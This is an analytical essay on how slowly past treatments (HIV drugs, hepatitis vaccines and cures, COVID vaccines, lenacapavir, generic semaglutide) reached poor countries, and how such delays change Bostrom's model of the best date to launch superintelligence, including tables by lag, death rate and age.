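| Treatment | First use in rich countries | Later reach |
|---|---|---|
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | Half of all people with HIV worldwide by 2016 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1982 | Half of infants worldwide by the mid-2000s |
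| Hepatitis C cures | 2013 | One in five people with the disease worldwide by 2022 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | December 2020 | A third of people in low-income countries by 2023, and little growth after that |

**HIV.** In 1996 doctors in rich countries began giving patients three drugs at once, which together stop the virus from multiplying. American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the next year. Treatment cost more than $10,000 a year, and hardly anyone in Africa could get it. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. Donors then set up the Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The United States also started its own program, PEPFAR. By the end of 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment, according to the UN's AIDS agency.

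AIDS deaths peaked in 2004 at about 2 million a year, eight years after the treatment appeared. Prompt access would not have saved all of these people, and the most careful estimate of deaths caused by the delay covers only South Africa. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the country with Botswana and Namibia, which had begun treating people sooner. They concluded in 2008 that more than 330,000 South Africans had died between 2000 and 2005 because their government failed to provide treatment it could have provided. Price was only part of the reason for the delay. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government restricted the drugs even when a manufacturer offered one free.

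**Hepatitis B.** The first vaccine cost about $100 for three doses. Within a decade, Asian manufacturers brought the price down to around a dollar a dose. But the WHO did not recommend the vaccine for all infants until 1992, and many poor countries started using it only after donors created the vaccine fund Gavi in 2000. That year, about 30% of the world's infants received three doses, but only about 5% of infants in Africa did. Global coverage is now 84%, but fewer than a fifth of African newborns get the extra dose at birth that best protects them from catching the virus from their mothers. There is no good estimate of how many deaths the delay caused, partly because many haven't happened yet. When people infected as babies develop liver cancer or cirrhosis, it is usually decades later, and the vaccine can't help them once they have the virus. Hepatitis B killed about 1.1 million people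 in 2022.

**Hepatitis C.** The United States approved the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in December 2013, and a 12-week course cost $84,000. Combined with other drugs, it cures more than 95% of patients. Its maker, Gilead, soon licensed Indian firms to sell copies in about 90 poorer countries, and the cheapest courses now cost about $60. Yet by 2022 only about 36% of people with hepatitis C had been diagnosed, largely because it causes few symptoms until the liver fails. Only 20% had been treated, and about 240,000 people died of the disease that year.

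Egypt, which had one of the highest hepatitis C infection rates in the world, set out to find and treat everyone infected. It negotiated a price of $900 for the drugs in 2014, and local firms later made them for much less. Over seven months in 2018 and 2019, the government tested almost 50 million people. It has treated more than 4 million since the cure arrived. The United States is far richer but did worse, leaving testing and treatment to patients and insurers. Health officials there found in 2023 that only about a third of people diagnosed over the previous decade had been cured.

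COVID-19 vaccines were tested in record time, and the first shipment from COVAX, the international sharing program, reached Ghana in February 2021, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating. But rich countries had already ordered most of the early supply, and India, facing its own epidemic, stopped exports for much of the year. COVAX shipped about 900 million doses in 2021, though it had hoped to ship about 2 billion. At the end of the year, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than a tenth in low-income countries.

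Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021. Sam Moore and colleagues at Warwick estimated that sharing vaccines fully according to need would have saved 1.3 million lives. Both figures come from models, and the second assumes much more sharing than any government came close to. Doses became plentiful in 2022, but vaccination in low-income countries stalled at about a third of the population. Many people there had already had the disease, and young populations were at lower risk from it. Amodei's remark that the vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone is about right for how long it took to make enough doses, but most people in the poorest countries never took one.

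### Lenacapavir and generic semaglutide

Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that is nearly 100% effective at preventing HIV, is the best evidence that these delays can shrink. The United States approved it for prevention in June 2025, and Eswatini received its first doses five months later, according to Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir*. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first new form of HIV prevention to reach richer and poorer countries in the same year.

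Generic lenacapavir arrived quickly because Gilead and donors had prepared for it. In October 2024, eight months before the drug was approved, Gilead licensed six companies to make copies. Indian Pharma Post's *Gilead delivers groundbreaking HIV prevention drug to Eswatini & Zambia* reports that these companies pay no royalties and can sell in 120 countries, and that Gilead will supply up to two million people at no profit until the copies are plentiful. Donors had also promised to buy the drug. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026, with Uganda expecting its own within days and Zimbabwe early in 2027, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). Two of the manufacturers have promised a price of about $40 a year, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. The first cheap copies of lenacapavir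 came 17 months after the original, compared with five years for HIV treatment drugs.

Few people have had the injection, though. When the first shipments landed in 2025, the campaign group AVAC (2025) called them a down payment on what countries needed. In May 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative, or CHAI (2026), counted about 11,000 people who had started and projected more than 600,000 by the end of the year. By July nearly 66,000 people in nine countries had started, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges*. Those countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14% of the year's plan. Each person needs two doses a year, so the people who had already started would use about two-thirds of them. South Africa, which launched the drug in June, had started 55,123 people at some 360 public facilities by September 7, according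 to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

Supply held the program back more than demand did. Eswatini set aside 10,000 doses for people due a second injection and had to turn new clients away in some months. In Mozambique, uptake fell partly because clinics ran short of the cards they use to send blood samples to a laboratory. The donors aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028, which is possible if the generic makers supply enough doses. So far, lenacapavir has been slow to reach most clinics, even though it arrived quickly in many countries.

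Generic semaglutide has spread through ordinary sales, without donors. The FDA first approved semaglutide in December 2017, and the Indian patent expired on March 20, 2026. Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026) reports that monthly sales in India rose from 114,000 units in February to about 434,000 in September, and that generics made up 74% of them. Average revenue per unit fell by 38%, from about 4,200 rupees to 2,600. Most of the growth came in the first few weeks, and sales were flat in August. If a unit lasts about a month, September's sales would cover less than half a percent of the roughly 100 million Indians with diabetes. Many Indians pay for medicines themselves, and 2,600 rupees a month is still too much for most of them. Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, expects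 that cheaper versions won't reach many of the poorest people.

Indian companies are also exporting the drug. According to Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets* (2026), Sun Pharma launched it in South Africa in July, and Dr Reddy's won approval in Brazil in November after an impurity and a packaging error had forced a recall in Canada. Ajanta will sell it in 26 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia, but doesn't expect to start before April 2027 because each country has to approve it first. Patients in some of those countries will have waited almost ten years for the drug.

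### Patents, money, clinics and trust

More intelligence would help with some causes of these delays much more than with others. Patents are a matter of law, and their owners or governments can remove them whenever they choose. Gilead's licenses cost it little, because most of the countries they cover could never have paid much. The licenses leave out Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, where Gilead hopes to charge more. Copying drugs without a license has become harder. Cipla could copy HIV drugs in 2001 because India did not then grant patents on medicines, but India has granted them since 2005. A superintelligence might find a different molecule that does the same job, but the AI's owner would probably patent that one too. Access to the first cures would therefore depend heavily on who controls the AI and what terms they offer.

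Robots and better chemistry could make many treatments cheap, though perhaps not cheap enough for the poorest countries. Governments in low-income countries spend only about $10 per person on health each year, so giving everyone a drug that costs $40 a year would take four times the entire health budget. Rapid growth would eventually help. A budget of $10 per person would reach $26 after ten years of 10% annual growth, or $62 at 20%. Until then, someone else would have to pay. Treating a billion people at $40 each would cost $40 billion a year, about as much as all donors together gave for health in 2025. An economy that superintelligence had made much richer could easily afford this, if its people wanted to pay for it.

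Manufacturers rarely expand production until someone has placed an order, and they need separate approval in each country. AI could forecast demand and prepare the applications quickly. Governments could agree now to accept one another's approvals.

Clinics are harder to supply than drugs. The WHO expects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries, and nearly a billion people depend on clinics without reliable electricity. Humanoid robots might eventually do much of this work, but rich countries with aging populations would want them too and could pay more. Designing treatments that need less from a clinic would be quicker, and a superintelligence should be good at that. An injection every six months requires fewer visits than most alternatives, and a single-dose vaccine that survives without refrigeration would require even fewer.

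Trust often depends on who offers the treatment. In 2003, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped polio vaccination for almost a year after rumors that the vaccine would make girls infertile. The virus spread from northern Nigeria to many countries that had been free of it. Kenya's lenacapavir program deals with similar fears by relying on people patients already know. It offers the drug at drop-in centers that sex workers, gay men and people who use drugs help to run, and it sends members of those groups to bars and truck stops to explain the drug. A superintelligence could write a more persuasive leaflet, but some people would trust a medicine less because an AI had designed it.

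### Aid cuts since 2025

Most HIV treatment in the poorest countries depends on foreign money, and much of that money disappeared in 2025. The US government froze nearly all its foreign aid in January and closed its aid agency, USAID, in July. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle, estimated that total health aid fell by 21% that year, from about $50 billion to $39 billion. In November donors pledged about $11 billion to the Global Fund, which had asked for $18 billion.

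Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. They based the estimate on how death rates had changed with USAID spending in the past, and assumed nobody would replace the money. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since the United States has kept paying for many HIV drugs and some governments have filled part of the gap. Even a fraction of that number would be a very large loss, caused by withdrawing treatments that already work.

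The lenacapavir program survived because American officials chose to keep it. South Africa launched the drug about a year and a half after the cuts hit some of its HIV programs (Africanews, *Ramaphosa hails Lenacapavir roll out as turning point in HIV fight*, 2026). The country has more people with HIV than any other, but American officials had said none of the doses they paid for would go there, and it got its supply through the Global Fund. Decisions like these can delay people's access to a cure by years, even if an AI finds it quickly.

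### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated that good health care would have saved 8.6 million of the people who died in low- and middle-income countries in 2016, or about 15% of everyone who died worldwide that year. They defined good care as the care provided in countries with strong health systems. About 3.6 million of these people had received no care, and the other 5 million had received care that was too poor to save them. Deaths among children and from HIV have fallen since then, so the number may be lower now.

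High blood pressure is a good test of whether cheap drugs reach the people who need them, because the pills are decades old and cost a few cents each. About 1.4 billion people have the condition, and the WHO reported in 2025 that only a little over one in five had it under control. People often don't know they have it, and those who do often stop taking the pills because they feel well. A superintelligence could hardly invent a cheaper treatment, but it might invent one that people need to take only once a year.

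AI could help soonest with the 5 million deaths from poor care. A nurse with a phone could get a second opinion on every patient, without any new drug, factory or trial. In 2025 the companies Penda Health and OpenAI reported results from nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study didn't find a clear improvement in patients' health, but it used a much weaker model than those available now. Ordinary AI can do this work, so it could go ahead even if superintelligence were delayed.

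### Amodei's estimate for poorer countries

Amodei is less confident that AI can spread its benefits evenly than that it can invent cures, because economies and governments involve many human constraints, including corruption. He still thinks a good fraction of the health benefits, "maybe 50%", could reasonably reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He suggests aiming for the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today, even if rich countries are healthier still.

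One of his reasons is that campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. Another is that AI could plan such campaigns better. Some inventions would also depend little on clinics. Scientists could in principle wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria with a gene drive, an altered gene that spreads through a wild population by itself, without treating millions of people one by one. But governments have to allow it. In August 2025 Burkina Faso shut down a research project that was working towards gene drives and had released a small number of modified mosquitoes there.

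He also describes a dream scenario in which poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 would reach about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's level, but only about $5,000 in five. No large country has grown that fast for a decade. He expects fewer problems within rich countries, because prices tend to fall and voters would demand access to treatments this good.

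His estimate is more optimistic than the record. None of the four older treatments reached half of the people who needed it in the poorest countries within ten years. Trials would take up part of his ten years, and a cure approved in the sixth year would have only four years to spread. Egypt cured most of its hepatitis C patients in about six years, but it had a pill taken for only 12 weeks and a government willing to test nearly every adult. A poorer country would probably need longer, and longer still for a treatment that people had to take for life.

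## How much delays weaken the case for acceleration

A new drug takes about ten years to go from its first human trial to approval, and important treatments have often taken another ten or more to reach most people in poor countries. If medicine kept to that pace, people might wait about 20 years after the launch for cures. A superintelligence could shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot. Bostrom's timing model leaves out this delay. The figures below that include a delay come from adding one to his formulas and are not his own.

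### A 20-year lag

Suppose that after a successful launch people go on dying at the old rate, m₀, for L years, and that everyone still alive then drops to the low rate, m₁. Someone alive at a successful launch can then expect this many more years:

V(L) = (1 − e^(−m₀L)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀L) / m₁

With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% a year before treatment and 0.07% after it, the share of people alive at launch who survive a 20-year lag to get the treatment is e^(−m₀L) = e^(−0.5) = 0.607, or about 61%. Averaged over everyone alive at launch, the waiting period contributes 15.7 years of life and the years after treatment contribute 0.607 × 1,400, or 849. The total is 865 years, compared with 1,400 with no lag.

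In the choice between launching now and never launching, the break-even catastrophe probability is 1 − 40/V. It falls from 97% to 95%.

To find the best launch date, put V in place of 1/m₁ in the formula for expected lifespan. The result is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − 1/V) ]

With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.0763 / 0.0238, or 1.60. Its logarithm is 0.47, and dividing by r, which is 0.0513, gives a best delay of 9.2 years. Without the lag it was 8.8. Even a 40-year lag makes little difference:

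| Lag | Share of people who live to get treatment | Expected years after a successful launch | Break-even catastrophe probability | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,400 | 97% | 8.8 years |
| 10 years | 78% | 1,099 | 96% | 9.0 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 865 | 95% | 9.2 years |
| 40 years | 37% | 540 | 93% | 9.7 years |

The best launch date barely moves because the lag shrinks the benefit and the harm of waiting by about the same proportion. Without a lag, waiting one more year at the best date adds 22.9 years to the average person's expected life by making the launch safer, plus the year lived in the meantime. It also takes away 23.9 years because some people die before the launch. With a 20-year lag, a successful launch adds less to people's lives, so the safety gain falls to 13.9 years and the loss to 14.9, while the year lived in the meantime stays the same.

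If cures would arrive 20 years after the launch of superintelligence regardless of when it happens, that lag is a poor reason to delay the launch. But it does make the launch a worse trade-off for nearly two in five people, who would face the full risk of catastrophe and die before the cures arrived.

### When an earlier launch brings cures only half as much sooner

The result changes if some of the work of delivering cures proceeds regardless of when superintelligence is launched. Suppose an immediate launch would bring cures in 20 years, and each year of delay postpones them by only six months, a pass-through of one half. A launch ten years from now would then bring cures in 25 years rather than 30, because some of that work would be done before the launch.

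Let k be the pass-through and C = 20 + kt the number of years from now until cures arrive after a launch at time t. Expected remaining life is

E(t) = [1 − p(t)] × [(1 − e^(−m₀C)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀C) / m₁] + p(t) × (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀

where p(t) is the catastrophe probability at launch. The first part covers a successful launch, after which people die at the old rate until year C. The second covers a failed one, which ends everyone's life at time t. For the same 50% risk and 5% progress, the best dates are:

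| Pass-through | Best delay | Risk at launch | Cures arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 years | 31% | 29 years from now |
| ¾ | 13 years | 26% | 30 years from now |
| ½ | 19 years | 19% | 30 years from now |

Halving the pass-through doubles the best delay. People get the cures at about the same time in all three cases, but the launch is much safer with a pass-through of one half. If an earlier launch didn't bring the cures forward at all, there would be no medical reason to launch before the 20 years were up.

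The rough calculation at the start, which counts lives rather than years, changes in the same way. With a pass-through of one half, a year's delay leads to about 31 million deaths instead of 62 million, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by a little under 0.4 percentage points, rather than 0.75.

These results are weaker evidence about the exact launch date than they seem. With a pass-through of one half, launching after 9.2 years instead of 19 reduces the average person's expected lifespan by only about 5%. But the lower pass-through also removes much of the loss from waiting, so someone who cares about anything besides their own lifespan can be careful without giving up much of that lifespan.

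Nobody has measured the pass-through, and it surely differs between treatments. Several projects described earlier have timelines that don't depend on AI. ARPA-H's program to measure aging will take five years regardless, and the FDA is already drafting rules on computer models and single trials. The 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint didn't depend on AI either. But nobody can test a drug until someone has designed it. If those tests make up most of the lag, the pass-through is close to 1.

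The pass-through also depends on how people use a delay. Governments could spend the years building permanent trial networks, opening old trial data to researchers and agreeing to accept one another's approvals. Each month this work takes off the lag offsets a month of delay for patients. If health agencies did nothing during a pause, the pass-through would be near 1, and the full number of deaths would count against the pause.

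### Treatments that add decades

A 20-year lag barely changes the break-even probability in Bostrom's main example because 1,400 years of life is so long, but it matters much more if treatments add decades instead of centuries. In his case of 60 years of life after the launch, a 20-year lag means people can expect 15.7 years from the waiting period and 0.607 × 60, or 36.4, from the time after treatment. The total is 52 years, only 12 more than they would have without superintelligence. The lag lowers the break-even probability from 33% to 23%.

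The lag takes away the same share of the gain in both cases, about 39%. It cuts a gain of 1,360 years to 825, which is still enormous beside the 40 years that people would risk. It cuts a gain of 20 years to 12, which is not. The table also includes a gain closer to Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan:

| Expected years once treated | Break-even, no lag | Break-even, 20-year lag | Best delay, no lag | Best delay, 20-year lag | Risk at launch with the lag |
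|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 95% | 8.8 years | 9.2 years | 31% |
| 120 | 67% | 55% | 16 years | 20 years | 18% |
| 60 | 33% | 23% | 30 years | 37 years | 8% |

The delays in this table assume a pass-through of 1. With a pass-through of one half and 120 years of life after treatment, the best delay is between 28 and 29 years and the risk at launch is about 12%. Someone who expects good medicine, but not an end to aging, therefore has reason to wait decades if the initial risk is as high as 50%.

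### Using real death rates

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At that rate, 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. The real figure is probably between 7% and 9%.

A better approximation starts at today's actual rate of 0.76% and lets it climb by about 3.7% a year as these people age, which doubles it every 19 years. This keeps the average at 40 more years. If h is the death rate at the time of the launch and there is no lag, the best time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

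(h − m₁) / (h + r)

In the example with 50% risk and 5% progress, this happens after 17 years. By then h has risen to 1.4% and the risk has fallen to 21%. Correcting the death rate roughly doubles the best delay.

A lag changes this result in an unexpected direction:

| | Constant 2.5% death rate | Death rate rising from 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 8.8 years | 17 years |
| 20-year lag, pass-through 1 | 9.2 years | 10 years |
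| 20-year lag, pass-through ½ | 19 years | 20 years |

With realistic death rates, a 20-year lag between launch and cures makes the best launch date earlier, because it changes who dies as a result of waiting. If cures come at launch, one more year of delay means losing the people who would die in the year before launch, when most of those now alive are still fairly young. If cures come 20 years after launch, it means losing those who would die in the year before the cures arrive. For a launch ten years from now, that is 30 years away, when the people now alive will be dying at about 2.3% a year, close to the rate Bostrom used.

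If the lag is long and the pass-through is full, the two errors in his assumptions nearly cancel, so his 8.8 years is close to correct. The example also shows that a 20-year wait for cures can be a reason to hurry. If people now in middle age will be old by the time treatment arrives, many of them will die during an extra year of delay.

The approximation is rough. Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is a little low, because he bases it on life expectancy at birth, and people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood. With an average of 44 years left, the best delay is 18 years without a lag and 12 with one. The effect of pass-through persists under all of these changes. When pass-through is one half, the best delay is about 20 years whichever set of death rates one uses.

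### Cures that would come anyway

All of these figures assume that people would never get a treatment for aging without superintelligence. Bostrom's first example compares 1,400 remaining years of life with superintelligence to 40 years without it, with no medical progress in the second case.

Ordinary progress against individual diseases doesn't change the comparison much. If it gave people five extra years on average, the break-even probability with 1,400 years at stake would stay at about 97%, and the best delay would rise from 8.8 years to a little over 10. Ordinary progress matters more if superintelligence would extend life less. If success meant 60 years of life, the five extra years would lower the break-even probability from 33% to 25%, or to 18% with a 20-year lag.

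A treatment for aging would have a far larger effect. Suppose that, without superintelligence, medicine would eventually produce the same treatment that gives people 1,400 years. The break-even for launching now, compared with never launching, would then be:

| When the treatment arrives without superintelligence | Break-even, no lag after launch | Break-even, 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 97% | 95% |
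| In 60 years | 75% | 60% |
| In 40 years | 61% | 38% |
| In 30 years | 51% | 21% |

A long delay before treatments reach people greatly weakens the case for acceleration. If a treatment is coming in 40 years anyway, a superintelligence that delivers it in 20 saves only the people who would have died in between, while everyone would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

In that case, even the best launch date can be worse than never launching. With 50% risk, 5% progress and a 20-year lag, launching at the best time gives people 481 years on average, while never launching and getting the treatment from ordinary medicine in 40 years gives them 540. The two plans are equal if ordinary medicine would take about 45 years. But if the treatment might never arrive without superintelligence, never launching is better only if a person is more than about 88% sure of getting it within 40 years.

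Past performance doesn't justify that much confidence. No drug has yet extended healthy life in people in a convincing trial, and life expectancy in the leading countries is rising slowly. AI short of superintelligence is a better reason for hope. It can already design molecules that do well in early trials, and Amodei expects it to produce most of the major cures. Someone who believes his forecast should think a treatment within 40 years is quite likely, and would then have much less reason to take a large risk for superintelligence.

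Weaker systems also have a head start, because trials of a drug that today's AI helped to design can begin now. If every drug needs ten years of testing, one that enters trials in 2027 could be approved in 2037, while the first drug from a superintelligence launched in 2035 couldn't be approved until at least 2045. The superintelligence's drug might still be much better.

One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to treat aging without superintelligence. Bostrom does acknowledge that such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, and he thinks it more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. But the complaint is fair, because without a probability readers can't tell how much weight to give the tables that assume no breakthrough.

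### Bostrom's scenarios of falling mortality

He does calculate what would happen if death rates fell before the launch. These scenarios use his more detailed model, in which life after the launch is twice as good, people care less about later years, and safety work speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence. In one version, that system already exists. Safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

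The best pause before launching then depends on what happens to the death rate:

| Initial risk | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Death rate falls to 0.07%, and people are more patient | Death rate doubles to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 7 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

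The same few numbers recur because safety work slows sharply after 1.3 years and again after 6.3, which makes those natural points to stop waiting. People discount future years at 1.5% in the "more patient" column and at 3% in the others. Bostrom doesn't give the best pauses for patient people whose death rate stays at 2.5%, so the "more patient" column mixes the effect of better medicine with the effect of patience.

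Abolishing most deaths doesn't lead to much longer pauses, partly because people are impatient. In the formulas, caring 3% less about each later year has much the same effect as a 3% yearly chance of dying. Adding a death rate of 2.5% gives a combined rate of 5.5% a year, which measures how much reason people have to hurry. Cutting the death rate to 0.07% lowers the combined rate only to 3.1%, more than half of the original.

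The other reason is the assumption that life after the launch will be twice as good. If people already had 1,400 years to live and superintelligence offered no improvement in quality, any risk of catastrophe would be too high. If it doubled the quality of life, launching would still raise expected quality-adjusted lifespan at any risk below 50%. In these scenarios, medicine has already saved people's lives, so curing disease is no longer a reason to accelerate, and the risk needs some other justification.

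A treatment could affect the best launch date before anyone receives it. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly delay the launch by 50 years. They would face five years at today's risk of death and 45 at about a tenth of it, which is equivalent to waiting about 9.5 years at today's risk. On this reasoning, a strong aging treatment that had done well in a large trial would be a reason to slow down even before production began.

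Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time is more likely to be for the worse. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or set off a war, while new medicines would take time to get through trials. In his scenario where the death rate doubles, the best pause is shorter or the same length. He is right that danger can grow faster than medicine can improve. But on his figures, a doubling would mean about 200 million extra deaths a year, more than three times the current annual total from all causes.

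He also mentions that developers might use a very capable system for particular tasks before releasing it fully. Drug design is an obvious candidate. Laboratories could start testing the results while safety researchers kept working, so part of the lag would pass during the pause instead of after it. This would lower the pass-through, but only if developers could keep the system confined while people acted on its designs.

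### Delaying one step of AI development

Companies and governments can delay only particular steps, and how far this moves the launch of superintelligence depends on what else continues in the meantime. Timing models instead treat the launch date as something people can set.

Anthropic's recent pause, for example, may have only a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the pause postpones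 dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research, which is most of the work that leads to better models, continues during the six weeks.

Other measures can delay superintelligence by longer than they last. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment, by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model, but they stay fairly small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

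| What is delayed or limited | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One training run, by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Use of each new model in AI research, by 14 days | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Use of each new model in AI research, by 60 days | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
| Computing power for making AI more capable, capped at 15% | Very rapid AI progress begins about a year later |

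The last estimate, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. All four estimates come from the same group or its model, so they don't confirm one another. Lifland describes his figures for waiting periods as medians of wide ranges. But whatever the exact numbers are, delaying a step that isn't holding up the rest of the work changes little.

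At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-week delay to cures would mean about 7 million deaths. If the pause postpones superintelligence by only two or three days, the figure is 340,000 to 510,000, even assuming that cures are delayed by just as long and would have reached everybody. If each day's delay to superintelligence delays treatment by only half a day, the figure falls to 170,000 to 255,000. Taking the middle of each range, a critic who blamed Anthropic's pause for 7 million deaths would overstate its effect by a factor of about 17 with the full delay to treatment, or 34 with half the delay.

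A short pause that delays the launch by two or three days gives researchers elsewhere almost no extra time, so its safety benefit has to come from what Anthropic does to its own model. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Halting all AI research for that long would presumably delay the launch by nearly as much, and deaths from the delay would increase in proportion unless medical research made good progress in the meantime.

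Some ways of slowing AI could help medicine. Larsen and Dean want companies to move computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, the share for capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Those customers include hospitals and drug companies, which could have more AI to work with during the slowdown than before it, and could start testing the results years before any superintelligence was ready.

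## Which people now alive would gain

The best launch dates worked out so far are averages over everyone now alive, but a 20-year-old can wait decades for a treatment, while most 80-year-olds won't live another ten years. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives the number of people out of 100,000 who would reach each age at 2024 death rates. Of the 88,595 who reach 60, 58,997 reach 80, so a 60-year-old has a 67% chance of living another 20 years.

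| Age now | Alive in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Over 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 40 | 99% | 97% | 92% | 81% |
| 60 | 95% | 88% | 67% | 29% |
| 80 | 74% | 44% | 4% | Close to 0 |

The years count from today, so if the launch is 5 years away and cures take another 15, the 20-year column applies. With a total wait of about 9 years, half of today's 80-year-olds would die before the cures arrived. For half of today's 60-year-olds to miss them, the wait would have to be about 25 years. The figure is 44 years for 40-year-olds and 63 for 20-year-olds.

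People of the same age also differ a great deal in how long they are likely to live. At 60, Black men in the United States have a 50% chance of living another 20 years, compared with 85% for Asian women. Someone with advanced cancer may have only months to live, whatever their age.

The same life table also gives the chance that a person would be saved if cures came five years sooner:

| Age now | Cures in 5 years instead of 10 | In 20 years instead of 25 | In 30 years instead of 35 |
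|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 40 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 60 | 7% | 17% | 18% |
| 80 | 30% | Under 4% | Close to 0 |

If cures are near, 80-year-olds gain far more from extra speed than anyone else. If cures are 20 or 30 years away, nearly all of today's 80-year-olds will die before the cures arrive, even with the extra speed, and people now around 60 gain the most.

### The best launch date at each age

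Bostrom doesn't give launch dates by age, but his timing model produces them if American death rates at each age replace his constant 2.5%. With his example of a 50% initial risk, 5% safety progress a year and 1,400 years of life after treatment, the best delays are:

| Age now | Cures at launch | Cures 20 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 years | 23 years |
| 40 | 23 years | 12 years |
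| 60 | 12 years | Under a year |
| 80 | Under a year | Launch now |

The interests of young and old people conflict sharply over when to launch superintelligence. If cures come at launch, launching today gives a 20-year-old 700 more years of life on average, while waiting 35 years gives about 1,220. The same wait would leave the average 80-year-old with only the 9 years they already expect.

The bottom right entry is the least convincing. An 80-year-old has a 4% chance of surviving a 20-year lag, and an immediate launch is optimal in the model because 4% of 1,400 years is about 50 years. But this person would accept a 50% chance of dying at once for about a 2% chance of living to receive the treatment. If treatment gave 120 more years instead of 1,400, launching now would cut the average 80-year-old's remaining life from 9.4 years to about 7.

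### Priority to the worse off

Governments and economists often give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a principle philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favors launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and sick are also more likely to die before a launch becomes safer.

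He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, so poor people might have more time to wait. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He says the youth of poorer populations narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it.

The argument is harder to apply to age, because people disagree about whether an old person is worse off than a young one. Bostrom discusses four answers:

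| What makes a person badly off | Who gets priority | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people, by his estimate | Earlier |
| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

He rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for being younger.

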